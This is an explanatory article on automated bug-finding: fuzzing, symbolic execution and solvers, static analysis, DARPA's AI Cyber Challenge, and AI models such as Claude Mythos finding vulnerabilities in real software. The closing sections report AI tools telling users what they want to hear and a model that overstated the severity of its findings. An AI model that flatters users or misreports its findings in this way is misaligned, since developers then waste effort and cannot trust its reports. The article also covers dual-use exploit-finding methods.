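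Böhme and Falk explain that this happens because some bugs are much rarer than others. If each input triggers a bug with probability p, the chance of finding the bug within N tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. That chance is close to zero when N is far below 1/p and close to one when N is far above it. So N tries find roughly the bugs with p greater than 1/N, and doubling N adds those with p between 1/(2N) and 1/N.

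Suppose a program's most common bug turns up once in 1,000 tries, the next once in 2,000, the next once in 4,000, and so on. At a thousand tries a second, the tenth bug takes about nine minutes, the twentieth about six days and the thirtieth about 17 years. Adding a second machine would halve these times, but would find only about one more bug in any fixed period.

This pattern depends on the bugs' rarity varying by many orders of magnitude. Böhme and Falk note that it fails if all bugs are equally likely or if only one is left. Their evidence on actual vulnerabilities comes from only 25 benchmark programs. The one exception in the coverage data was libxml2, where AFL's progress suddenly sped up. The 90-day runs showed two separate phases of steady growth, perhaps because the fuzzer had got past a check that had been blocking it.

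If the pattern holds, a defender who fuzzes first has a large advantage over an attacker with the same fuzzer. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google finds nothing new in a month on 25,000 machines, then switches to 2.5 million and finds five critical bugs. Once Google has fixed those, an attacker would need 250 million machines to find at most five more in a month. The advantage exists only where people install the fixes, because rediscovering a known bug takes little computing power.

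But the exponential growth in computing applies to running the same fuzzer on the same code. In the four-byte example, keeping progress reduced the number of tries from 4.3 billion to 4,096, a factor of about a million, which is equivalent to doubling the number of machines 20 times. Cornelius Aschermann, a practitioner whom Böhme and Falk quote, says that the difficulty of finding a bug isn't fixed, and that better mutations and feedback can reduce the work by orders of magnitude. A new sanitizer can also expose bugs that the old inputs had been triggering unnoticed. And the first hours of fuzzing code that nobody has fuzzed before are still productive and take little computing.

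The record of OSS-Fuzz is consistent with this picture but doesn't test it. After the service's first five months, Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that it had found over 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential vulnerabilities, in 47 projects, and was processing 10 trillion test inputs a day. Google's latest totals, from May 2025, are over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects. The average was about 21 bugs per project after five months and only about 50 after more than eight years, which suggests that much of the growth came from adding projects. These averages can't show how quickly fuzzing stops finding new bugs in any one program, because many projects joined late and developers kept changing the code.

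## How does symbolic execution solve for an input that breaks a program?

A fuzzer struggles with conditions that very few inputs meet, such as a comparison of eight bytes at once. A person who reads the code can often work out the right input directly. *Symbolic execution* automates this kind of reasoning. It runs a program on unknowns instead of values and solves for inputs that reach a chosen point. Take this program:

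```
read x, y                    // 32-bit whole numbers
if (3*x + 7 == 52)
    if (y > x)
        crash
```

Only one of the 4.3 billion possible values of x meets the first condition, so random guessing would take billions of tries. A symbolic execution tool starts with x and y unknown. At the first `if`, both outcomes are possible, so the tool splits the run into two copies and records which condition holds in each. The copy in which 3x + 7 = 52 splits again at the second `if`. The program therefore has three paths, and the conditions that an input must meet to follow a path are its *path condition*:

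- 3x + 7 ≠ 52 (the program ends normally)
- 3x + 7 = 52 and y ≤ x (the program ends normally)
- 3x + 7 = 52 and y > x (the program crashes)

The tool passes the third path condition to a *solver*, a program that searches for values that make the condition true. Here x must be 15 and y can be any larger number, so the solver might return x = 15 and y = 16. Anyone can check the result by running the original program on those two numbers. If a path condition has no solution, such as one that requires x to be both above 10 and below 5, the tool drops that path.

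Symbolic execution can find crashes that aren't explicitly written into the program. KLEE, a tool that Cadar, Dunbar and Engler (2008) applied to hundreds of programs, treats every dangerous operation as a hidden branch. In the last-name program, it would check before each write whether `i` could lie outside the array. On the path where 21 characters have arrived without a line break, `i` is 20, which is outside the array. The path condition requires only that none of the 21 characters is a line break, so the solver can choose almost any characters.

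### Why the solver is usually fast

A *SAT solver* takes a formula with true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. An *SMT solver* (for "satisfiability modulo theories") does the same for formulas about numbers, arrays and other data that programs use. A common method is to replace each 32-bit number with 32 true-or-false variables, express additions and comparisons as operations on single bits, and give the resulting formula to a SAT solver.

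Even the four-line program above turns into a formula with a few hundred variables, far too many for trying every combination, yet a solver needs a fraction of a second. Most modern SAT solvers owe their speed to *conflict-driven clause learning*, which means that they work out why a guess failed and never repeat the mistake. Suppose that a large formula contains these three conditions:

(not a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c)

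If the solver guesses that a is true, the first condition forces b to be true and the second forces c to be true, which violates the third. The solver traces the contradiction back to the guess about a and adds a new condition, "not a", to the formula. Without this condition, a simple search that guessed ten other variables before a might run into the same contradiction under all 1,024 combinations of those ten. Conditions learned this way usually involve several variables, but even one with three variables rules out an eighth of all combinations of values.

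This works best when each contradiction has only a few causes, which is often true of formulas from real code because most parts of a program depend on few others. Cadar and colleagues give the example of a path condition that requires i < j, j < 20 and k > 0. A solver needs only the first two conditions to find out whether i can be 20, so KLEE leaves out the third. KLEE also stores earlier answers because the same questions often recur.

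Researchers have tried to turn this intuition into a theory. In formulas from industry, variables tend to form clusters, appearing in conditions mostly with others in the same cluster. But clustering alone can't explain the solvers' success. In *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure*, Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016) proved that satisfiability remains NP-hard for strongly clustered formulas, and that certain random formulas with clusters are almost always hard for this type of solver.

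Li, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas*, looked instead at how clusters nest inside larger clusters. From measures of this nesting in 10,869 formulas, they could tell which of five categories a formula came from about 99% of the time and predict much of the variation in solving time. They stress that this is a correlation, and that nobody yet has a full mathematical explanation of why solvers can handle industrial formulas with tens of millions of variables. Engineers generally have to run a solver on a particular formula to find out whether it is easy to solve.

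Solver competitions give an idea of how often a solver can solve a formula within a time limit. The 2025 SMT competition allowed 1,200 seconds per formula. On formulas about fixed-width numbers, such as 32-bit integers, the best solver solved 10,523 of 10,703, including 10,101 that took at most 24 seconds each (SMT-COMP, *Competition results for the QF_BV logic in the Single Query Track*, 2025). Adding arrays brings the formulas close to the ones KLEE produces. On those, the best solver solved 7,555 of 7,574 and needed an average of 1.2 seconds of processor time for each (SMT-COMP, *Competition results for the QF_ABV logic in the Single Query Track*, 2025).

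Solvers do much worse when formulas can contain statements about all possible values, such as "every slot in the array holds zero". The best solver solved only 1,315 of 2,487 formulas in a set that allows such statements (SMT-COMP's *ABV (Single Query Track)* (2025)). Path conditions usually don't need them.

Competitions for plain SAT solvers have lower success rates, partly because the organisers look for challenging formulas. In 2025 the winner solved 327 of 400 within 5,000 seconds each, as Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025), in *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, report. More hardware helps only up to a point. In the 2026 competition, according to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), the solver Mallob handled 300 formulas on 32 processor cores within 1,000 seconds each, and 301 on 800 cores within 200 seconds each. If both runs used the same formulas, up to five times as much processor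 time per formula bought one extra solution. (SAtRes is the research group behind Mallob.)

### Too many paths

A fast solver doesn't help if there are too many path conditions to solve. A program with n independent branches in a row has up to 2ⁿ paths, a problem known as *path explosion*. A small example, adapted from slides by Molnar, in *Whitebox Fuzzing*, is a variant of Böhme's four-byte lock:

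```
read s                       // four bytes
count = 0
if (s[0] == 'b') count = count + 1
if (s[1] == 'a') count = count + 1
if (s[2] == 'd') count = count + 1
if (s[3] == '!') count = count + 1
if (count == 4) crash
```

The first four branches give 2⁴ = 16 paths, and thirty such branches would give over a billion. Loops add more paths because each pass can add another branch. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (2016) points out that a loop whose length depends on the input may produce infinitely many. Even small programs can have many paths. When Cadar and colleagues ran KLEE on standard UNIX tools, the number of unfinished paths peaked at an average of 51,385 per tool. The highest peak was 95,982, for `hostid`, which only prints a number identifying the computer.

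One remedy is to combine symbolic execution with ordinary runs, an approach called *concolic* execution (from "concrete" and "symbolic"). *Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing*, by Godefroid, Levin and Molnar, describes how Microsoft's tool SAGE does this: it runs the program on a valid input, records the conditions along the way, and then reverses them one at a time. Suppose the first input to the program above is "good". None of its four characters matches, so SAGE records four conditions: the first character isn't "b", the second isn't "a", and so on. Reversing each in turn gives "bood", "gaod", "godd" and "goo!". SAGE then treats these inputs the same way, and after at most 15 new inputs it has covered every path, including the one for "bad!".

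This doesn't reduce the number of paths, but a valid input already takes the tool deep into the program. Every new input is also a useful test, so the tester can stop at any time. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) explains that the solver has less work too, because a path the program has just followed must be possible. When the program calls something the tool can't analyse, such as the operating system, the tool can use the value the call returned.

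Another remedy is to merge paths. After the first `if` in the example, the two copies of the run differ only in whether `count` is 0 or 1. The tool can combine them into a single run in which `count` is 1 if the first character is "b" and 0 otherwise. If it does this after each line, one run replaces 16. But the solver then gets a more complicated formula, so merging can shift the difficulty to the solver instead of removing it. *Neuro-Symbolic Execution* (2018) describes a method that merges two runs only after estimating how hard the combined formula would be.

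Testers can also limit the search. In one example, Cadar and colleagues gave KLEE two minutes and at most three command-line arguments of up to ten characters each. Testers can exclude parts of the code by hand, too, according to *Benchmarking Symbolic Execution Using Constraint Problems* (2020). These limits make the search manageable, but they also hide bugs. If a tester limited the last name to ten characters, the search would never find the overflow in the last-name program.

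Finally, a tool can leave most of the work to a fuzzer, which can run a program thousands of times in the time a solver spends on one hard formula. The fuzzer explores the easy branches until it stops reaching new ones. Symbolic execution then computes an input that satisfies the condition blocking it, and the fuzzer adds that input to its seeds and continues.

### What KLEE and SAGE found

Cadar and colleagues used KLEE to test all 89 programs in the GNU core utilities, which include everyday commands such as `ls` for listing files. These were a difficult target because people had used them daily for years and random testing in 1995 had found few failures. In about 89 hours, KLEE generated tests that executed 84.5% of the lines of code, 16.8 percentage points more than the developers' own tests, built up over 15 years. KLEE also found ten fatal errors, three of which were more than 15 years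 old.

KLEE found 56 serious bugs in 452 programs with 430,000 lines of code in total. Most were crashes in command-line tools, and attackers often can't exploit such crashes, but one was a security flaw in the kernel of the HiStar operating system.

SAGE had a more direct effect on security because Microsoft used it on programs that open files from strangers, such as image viewers and media players. *Random Testing for Security* (2007) reports more than 30 new bugs in shipped Windows applications, several of them potentially exploitable. *Billions and Billions of Constraints* reports that SAGE and similar tools ran for over 400 machine-years between 2007 and 2012, and found a third of all the bugs that file fuzzing revealed during the development of Windows 7.

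*Symbolic Execution in Practice* surveys recent uses of the technique on vulnerabilities, malicious software, network protocols and firmware (the software built into devices). It identifies solving as still the largest bottleneck on large programs, and describes tools that save effort by targeting the code most likely to be vulnerable.

Language models now compete with symbolic execution. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition for systems that find and patch vulnerabilities without human help, all seven finalists ran fuzzers in parallel. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists only Team Atlanta as using concolic execution to help its fuzzers. Four teams, including Team Atlanta, used language models to write inputs that would get the fuzzers past branches where they were stuck, a task that earlier hybrid tools used a solver for. Team Atlanta won, but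 Zhang and colleagues caution that the competition's logs rarely show which technique was responsible for a success.

### A branch that nobody can solve

None of the remedies above helps with a program that overflows an array only when the SHA-256 hash of its input equals a stored number. SHA-256 is a common hash function whose results are 256 bits long. It causes no path explosion, and the path condition is easy to write down because the hash consists of ordinary operations on bits. But nobody knows how to solve the resulting formula in a practical amount of time, and guessing would take about 2²⁵⁶ tries, or 10⁷⁷.

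This difficulty is deliberate. Like cipher designers, the designers of a hash function try to make practically every instance hard, and a solver that could routinely reverse SHA-256 would have broken it. (If the secret input is a common password, however, an attacker can hash a list of common passwords and look for a match.)

An attacker seldom needs to get through such a branch. Programmers put hash checks in front of code, usually to keep strangers out, but a program has to receive and parse a stranger's message before checking it. The attacker can look for flaws in the code that does this, because a programmer can accidentally leave out a length check anywhere the program handles ordinary input.

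Many checks that involve a hash also aren't obstacles. For example, a file may contain a hash of its own contents so that the program can detect damage. An attacker who changes the file can compute the new hash and replace the old one with it, without having to reverse the hash function.

This is an argument about how people build programs, not a count of where vulnerabilities lie. But it fits how attackers worked at the time of *SAGE* (Godefroid, Levin and Molnar, 2012), which describes their two main methods as reading a program's machine code and making random changes to valid inputs.

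### Analysers that miss bugs on purpose

KLEE reports an error only when it has an input that triggers the error, so it raises few false alarms but can miss bugs. Many *static analysers*, which examine code without running it, also give up soundness on purpose, although they don't produce a triggering input. Suppose a program gets a message's length from a function in another company's library, then copies that many characters into an array with 20 slots. A sound analyser that can't examine the library's code has to raise an alarm, because the length might be 21. An unsound one can leave out the alarm unless it has specific evidence of a problem, such as that the length comes straight from the network and the program never compares it with 20.

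Some analysers look for inconsistencies instead. If a program checks the result of a function in 99 places but not in the hundredth, the analyser can flag the hundredth without a description of what the function does. The warning may be wrong, and the analyser will miss the bug if the programmer forgot the check everywhere.

An analyser that is allowed to miss some bugs can produce a list of warnings short enough for someone to read. As an invented example, suppose a program has 100 real overflows. A sound analyser reports all of them among 10,000 warnings, while an unsound one gives 80 warnings, of which 60 are real. If each warning takes ten minutes to check, a reviewer needs almost 17 hours per real bug with the sound tool and about 13 minutes with the unsound one. This trade-off is why tool makers accept missed bugs.

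A short list of suspected bugs is also a good starting point for other tools. Zhang and colleagues report that five of the seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge used static analysers, language models and lists of risky functions to pick out possible bugs, and that most of the five then tried to construct an input that would trigger each one. A false alarm in such a system uses some computing time, but nobody has to check it.

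However, the imaginary program still contains the 40 overflows that the unsound analyser missed. After the programmers fix the other 60, the analyser may give no warnings, but an attacker using a different tool could still find one of the 40.

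## What did DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge show?

Fuzzers, symbolic execution and static analysers miss different bugs, so it makes sense to combine them. DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, has held two competitions for *cyber reasoning systems*, programs that find and patch vulnerabilities without human help.

The Cyber Grand Challenge ran from 2014 to 2016, before today's language models existed. Its systems had to detect, exploit and patch flaws in simplified programs, working from machine code instead of source code. They used techniques such as fuzzing and symbolic execution, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper by the team that won the AI Cyber Challenge. Virtualization Review (2025) attributes the earlier contest's modest practical effect to the weak machine learning of the time and the contest's own limitations.

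The AI Cyber Challenge ran from 2023 to 2025 and used real open source software. Language models were central to it, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI donated credits for using their models. Seven of the 42 teams in the 2024 semifinal reached the final in the summer of 2025. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won the first prize of $4 million.

### The rules of the final

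The seven systems ran on their own for about 143 hours and analysed 53 challenge projects. Each project was a version of a real program in C or Java, such as curl, which transfers files, or PDFBox, which processes PDF documents. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

Only 48 of the projects counted towards the score. According to Zhang and colleagues, who studied the competition's database and the teams' code, these projects contained 63 planted flaws, 40 in C and 23 in Java. Experts had written most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on old vulnerabilities, so that a language model couldn't just reproduce a memorised answer. In 16 projects the flaws could be anywhere in the code, and a system had 12 hours to look. In the other 32, it received a set of changes to the code and had six hours to find any flaws they introduced. The sets of changes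 that contained planted flaws were 163 to 1,407 lines long.

Trail of Bits (2025), the security firm that came second, explains that a system had to prove it had found a flaw by submitting an input that crashed the program or triggered a sanitizer. Such an input is a finite witness in the earlier sense, so the organisers could check it by running the program. They also supplied *harnesses*, small programs that pass an input to the part of the code under test. A system didn't have to show that an attacker could do more than cause the crash.

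A proof of a vulnerability earned up to two points and a patch up to six, since a fix saves developers more work than a report does. Systems could also earn points by judging a static analyser's warnings and by bundling submissions about the same flaw. Slow submissions earned less, and a system with many wrong submissions lost part of its score. The organisers checked the patches by hand after the competition, according to *PatchIsland* (2026).

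### Counting the flaws

Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). The slides by DARPA's programme manager, Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* give 77% and 61% because DARPA first announced a total of 70 planted flaws, which the organisers later corrected to 63. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) has the corrected figures, but describes the 68% as a share of the vulnerabilities that the teams identified, when it is a share of all 63. The teams patched 80% of the flaws they found.

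In the semifinal, the teams had found 22 of 59 planted flaws and patched 15. Some of the improvement in the final may come from changes to the contest. For example, a semifinal system could get credit for a patch only if it had also found an input that triggered the flaw. In the final, the organisers tested patches against every team's inputs.

The total of 54 also combines the work of seven systems. Team Atlanta had the most accepted proofs, 43, but some of these may have been for real flaws, which also earned points.

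DARPA reported that the teams found 18 real flaws, meaning ones nobody had planted. Six were in C and 12 in Java. One project's developers had independently found and fixed one of them. The teams also supplied 11 patches, all for Java. Zhang and colleagues count 25 real flaws in ten projects and report that 12 of those flaws were patched. Neither source explains the difference. DARPA published its figure within weeks of the final, so later analysis may have confirmed more flaws, or attributed crashes that DARPA had treated as one flaw to several.

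These real flaws vary in importance. The list includes memory errors in curl and Wireshark, but most of the Java entries are crashes caused by running out of memory or stack space. An attacker might use such a crash to take a service down, but it doesn't let them run their own code.

### What $152 paid for

DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per competition task. Carney defines this as the cost of one success, which could be a proof, a patch, a bundle or a correct judgement of a warning, rather than the cost of analysing one project. The teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models. At $152 each, the total would pay for about 2,360 successes.

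This is far more than the roughly 590 submissions, both correct and incorrect, that Zhang and colleagues list after removing duplicates, so the average probably includes duplicates. Duplicates were easy to produce. One team, Lacrosse, submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

The total works out to about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws, but this overstates the cost of running a single system, because the seven teams repeated each other's work. Theori, which came third, spent $31,800 and had 34 accepted proofs, or about $940 per proof. That money also paid for its patches. Team Atlanta spent about $2,400 per accepted proof. These sums leave out salaries and the two years spent building the systems. They are small compared with the larger rewards that companies pay for bug reports, which DARPA says can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars.

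Trail of Bits points out that the two highest-scoring teams also spent the most on language models. This doesn't show that spending more finds more flaws, because a system that crashes early stops both using language models and earning points.

### What language models added

Zhang and colleagues ran a standard fuzzer on the same projects to see how much of this work ordinary fuzzing could have done. They gave each harness 16 processor cores for up to six hours, repeated the experiment three times, and counted a flaw as found if any run triggered it. The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 planted flaws.

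It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The Java programs often expected highly structured input, and their seed files were worse. Many of the Java flaws also made a program hang or exhaust its memory, which slows a fuzzer down. The organisers deliberately made some of the C flaws easy, to test how well the systems could patch flaws and tell similar ones apart.

The fuzzer had an easier task than the contestants did, because Zhang and colleagues ran it only on harnesses they knew could reach a planted flaw. A contestant analyzing Wireshark had to divide its effort among 47 harnesses. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a longer run or a different fuzzer might have found more flaws.

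The teams found 22 of the 29 flaws that the fuzzer missed, eight in C and 14 in Java. Zhang and colleagues mainly credit the language models, because few teams had improved their fuzzers in other ways. Three teams that relied on little more than basic fuzzing and language models each found several of the 22. The evidence is reasonable but indirect, because nobody has rerun the systems with the models switched off.

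Fifteen of the 22 flaws were in projects where the system received a set of changes. A model could read the changed lines, identify what had become unsafe and write an input to trigger it. Two teams also used an older technique that steers a fuzzer towards chosen code, but neither found a flaw of this kind that all the others missed. Attackers can see the same changes in a public project, so the hint also exists outside the contest. But it makes the search much easier than looking for a flaw in all five million lines of Wireshark.

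Models also helped with inputs that have to follow a complicated format. Consider this invented program:

```
read data
text = decompress(data)      // stops if data is damaged
if (text starts with "size=")
    n = the number after "size="
    write n characters into an array of 20
```

Almost any random change to a compressed file damages it, so a fuzzer rarely gets past the second line. A symbolic execution tool would have to turn the whole decompression routine into a formula. But a model that has read the code can write a short script that compresses the text "size=500" with a standard library. The teams generally had their models write scripts like this instead of the inputs themselves.

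This works because decompression is easy to reverse, unlike the hash functions discussed earlier. The planted flaws included several such obstacles, including compression, web address encoding, text patterns and mathematical conditions. In other cases the model had to learn a file format from the source code, for example to build a PDF with an embedded form.

### The flaws that nobody found

The teams and the fuzzer all missed the same seven planted flaws. Two of these were in C code, both in curl, and a system could reach them only by getting an input through several cryptographic steps. The steps for one flaw used simple operations on bits (XOR and shifts), while those for the other combined the standard cipher AES with Base64, a way of writing data as text.

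Zhang and colleagues attribute the models' failures to mistakes that added up over several steps, and they suggest letting a model check its steps with other tools. That seems a much smaller problem than breaking a cipher, which finding these flaws did not require. XOR and shifts are easy to undo, and anyone with the key can compute AES in a fraction of a second.

The remaining five were in Java. Zhang and colleagues describe one PDFBox harness with six planted flaws, four that made the program hang and two that exhausted its memory. Once the fuzzer found an input that caused a hang, it kept hitting the same hang and never reached the code behind it. Different hangs also looked so similar that systems discarded them as duplicates. A person would probably have fixed the first hang and carried on, but no team's system tried this.

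### Patches are harder to check

The accuracy of the patches varied widely between the teams, as these figures from Zhang and colleagues show. The patch counts leave out duplicates.

| Team | Final score | Patches submitted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 37 | 83.8% |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 24 | 79.2% |
| Theori | 210.7 | 63 | 31.7% |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 60 | 23.3% |
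| Shellphish | 135.9 | 11 | 100% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 4 | 75.0% |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 3 | 33.3% |

The low figures for Theori and Fuzzing Brain come mostly from bursts of bad patches on one or two projects. Even so, Theori lost 16.3 points for inaccuracy and finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits, so it would have placed second without its wrong submissions. Shellphish's perfect record covers only 11 patches. Its system filtered patches strictly, partly by fuzzing the patched program for five minutes.

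A patch is harder to check than a proof of a vulnerability, because no finite number of runs can confirm that it removed the flaw without changing anything else. Every system rebuilt the program and reran known crashing inputs, and all but one also ran the project's own tests. Some added further checks, such as a short fuzzing run or having a language model review the patch.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often faulty patches pass the basic checks. They gave a working proof of each planted flaw to two general patching tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code. After the automatic checks, human reviewers rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches and 26 of the other tool's 57. Some patches treated only the symptom, for example by stopping an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds. A patch to an image library stopped the crash but changed the colours at the edges of pictures. In *Frontier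 Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested two newer models, from 2026, on six serious vulnerabilities and found that they seldom produced a complete fix without side effects.

### A contest of reliability

Team Atlanta scored almost 80% more than Trail of Bits, but much of the gap came from systems breaking down, so the scores are weak evidence of whose methods find more flaws. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on and then almost stopped scoring. Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause was a Wireshark project whose compiled files took up about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's central machine ran out of memory and never recovered. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its submission code, and even Team Atlanta's system failed on every project based on the Java library POI.

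Teams also missed flaws that plain fuzzing could find because of smaller oversights. One planted flaw crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that tried each input once discarded a valid proof of it. Another needed a sanitizer for arithmetic errors, and only Trail of Bits handled it correctly.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably did only standard fuzzing and simple patching would have finished in the top three. Many of them belonged to Team Atlanta, which won the competition, and a gift from the team helped pay for the study, so one might have expected them to describe the winner more favorably.

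The 86% also doesn't measure what share of flaws such systems would find in ordinary software. The organisers knew that each planted flaw could be triggered through one of their harnesses, and they excluded the five projects without harnesses from the scoring. Real software has flaws that no existing harness reaches and many that cause no crash, such as a missing check on who may read a file. A few of the planted flaws were also artificial back doors, labelled with the word "flag", that a patching tool only had to delete.

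### After the final

All seven teams released their systems as open source, but other people could hardly use them. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, explain that each system depended on the competition's cloud infrastructure, which no longer exists. They adapted Team Atlanta's system to run on ordinary machines and found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity, in eight projects that OSS-Fuzz already covers.

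DARPA also set aside $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important software. When this phase ended in March 2026, the teams had reported 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. DARPA paid out $830,000 of the money.

These were real flaws in widely used software, so they are better evidence of practical value than the planted ones. But the teams proposed their own targets, and nobody knows how many flaws they missed, so we can't calculate a success rate from the 83. The teams had changed their systems since the final to handle a wider range of inputs and write reports that people could read. Michael Brown of Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that better AI is extending automated tools to logic bugs, in which the code runs without crashing but does the wrong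 thing. The final's rules required a crash or a sanitizer report, which gave the systems little reason to look for such bugs.

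## How well do AI models find vulnerabilities in deployed software?

The systems in DARPA's final mostly searched for flaws that experts had planted. AI companies have since used newer models to search software that people depend on, such as the browser Firefox and the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), and have reported thousands of vulnerabilities. Like the 83 flaws that the finalists reported after the contest, these totals don't give a success rate. Some of them count a model's guesses, while others count flaws that the developers have fixed.

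Early finds were single bugs, such as a memory error in the database engine SQLite. Google announced in November 2024 that its Big Sleep system had found the error before the faulty code reached an official release. Google uses Big Sleep on its own systems and has promised to provide such tools to open source maintainers, according to ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source ‘AI slop’ reports*.

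In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, Heelan tested whether OpenAI's model o3 would find bugs he already knew about in the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The experiment led him to a new one. The model had no tools, so it could read the code but not run it.

### Guessing and testing

Newer systems let the model run programs as well as read them. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes one such system, which OpenAI has since renamed Codex Security. It doesn't rely on fuzzing. Instead, it works roughly like this:

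1. The model reads all of a project's code and writes a *threat model*, a description of what the program is supposed to protect and how.
2. It examines the code, or the latest changes to it, and proposes a flaw, with an explanation of what goes wrong.
3. It tries to trigger the flaw on an isolated machine. For a memory error, it can write an input and run the program on it with a sanitizer.
4. If the attempt succeeds, the system drafts a patch and passes everything to a human reviewer. If not, the model can try another input or drop the idea.

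In the last-name program, for example, a model might flag the missing length check and confirm the bug with a test that enters 21 letters. It might also flag a second function that copies names into a short array, having missed the code elsewhere that first cuts every name to 19 characters. When its test enters a long name and nothing goes wrong, the system discards the report without anyone having to review it.

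A single input can demonstrate an overflow, so checking the model's input with a sanitizer is quick even if the model needed hours to find it. The sanitizer's result doesn't depend on how well the model reasoned, so even a model that is usually wrong can be useful.

But the test has to run the program in a way that a user could. If the model had called the second function directly with a long name, the sanitizer would have reported an overflow that no user of the program could cause. A system that keeps only the flaws it can reproduce may also discard real ones, because some need unusual hardware or a rare coincidence of timing.

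For its programme Patch the Planet, OpenAI describes a system that reads CVE entries for past vulnerabilities, works out the pattern behind each one, and searches other code for the same mistake. Given the last-name flaw, such a system would look for other loops that copy text until the end of a line without counting the characters.

### Flaws that no tool can confirm

A sanitizer is no help with this invented program:

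```
void show_invoice(user u, int number) {
    if (signed_in(u))
        print(invoices[number]);     // but whose invoice is it?
}
```

Any signed-in customer can read other customers' invoices by changing the invoice number. This doesn't crash the program or break any of the sanitizer's rules. A model can write a test in which one customer requests another's invoice and the program prints it, but the test doesn't settle whether the program has a flaw, because it may be working as intended if all the users are accountants at the same firm.

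Whether a behavior counts as a logic flaw depends on the security policy, as it did for the DNS server that answered queries from strangers. Once someone has written the rule "customers may read only their own invoices", a test can check it automatically. Until then, a person has to decide. OpenAI reports that Aardvark found logic flaws during testing, so such flaws are harder to confirm than to propose.

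Without an automatic check, the results depend more on the model's own judgement, which can be biased. Grant Bourzikas, chief security officer of the internet company Cloudflare, argues that AI tools tend to give users what they ask for even when it isn't there, according to CyberScoop. A tool asked to find vulnerabilities may produce a report full of "could" and "might" that a person then has to investigate.

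### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic reports that many of the flaws Claude Mythos Preview found were ten or twenty years old. The oldest was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model also wrote exploits, including one that combined four vulnerabilities to escape a web browser's *sandbox*, the barrier that separates web pages from the rest of the computer.

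Anthropic ran Claude Mythos on 281 open source projects and had collected 23,019 possible vulnerabilities by 22 May 2026. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and judged 1,726 (90.8%) to be real, and that the projects' developers had fixed 97 by then.

The 90.8% probably doesn't apply to the other 21,119, because Anthropic is unlikely to have chosen the 1,900 at random. If it sent the most convincing ones first, a smaller share of the rest would be real. Even if only a tenth were real, that would add more than 2,000 vulnerabilities.

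The model was much worse at judging how serious its finds were. Of the 27 that had received CVE entries, it rated eight as critical, but only one of these kept that rating after outside scoring and the developers' review. The model overstated the severity of 13 of the 27 and understated one. For example, it rated a flaw in the storage software MinIO as critical, but the developers settled on medium because an attacker would already need a powerful credential and could then only read data. As in the invoice example, the correct judgment depends on who is supposed to have access to what, which is hard to learn from the code.

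Anthropic also gives selected organisations access to its models through Project Glasswing, so that they can find and fix flaws in their own software. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* describes a recording of an internal Microsoft meeting about the programme in May 2026. One slide listed 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs that Mythos Preview had found in April in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software. When an engineer asked whether the model lived up to the hype, a manager said yes. The recording is useful evidence because the speakers weren't addressing the public.

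By 2 November, Anthropic's total had risen to 37,966. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck examined the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public list. Of these, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn 419, which left 5,276 separate flaws. Developers had fixed 217 of them.

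Garrity also questions Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are real. The result depends on whether duplicates count as real. If they do, the figure is 94.3%, since only the withdrawn entries are excluded. Counting only entries that describe a separate flaw gives 72%. Both figures are reasonable, but the second is a better guide to how many vulnerabilities the programme has found.

Developers may not have got to the unfixed findings yet, so the small number of fixes doesn't show that those findings are false. Developers' conclusions after examining the reports are a more direct test. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer project curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. By 6 November he had analysed 34, found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities, and confirmed six as low-severity flaws.

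This is far below the 90.8% from May. One possible reason is that Anthropic had begun sending unverified reports in bulk to developers who asked for them, nearly 5,000 by October. Another is that people and fuzzers have searched curl for years, so fewer real flaws may remain. Suppose a model finds every real flaw in a project but also raises 20 false alarms. In neglected code with 180 real flaws, 90% of its 200 reports are correct. In well-tested code with only 15 real flaws left, 43% of its 35 reports are correct, although the model is no worse.

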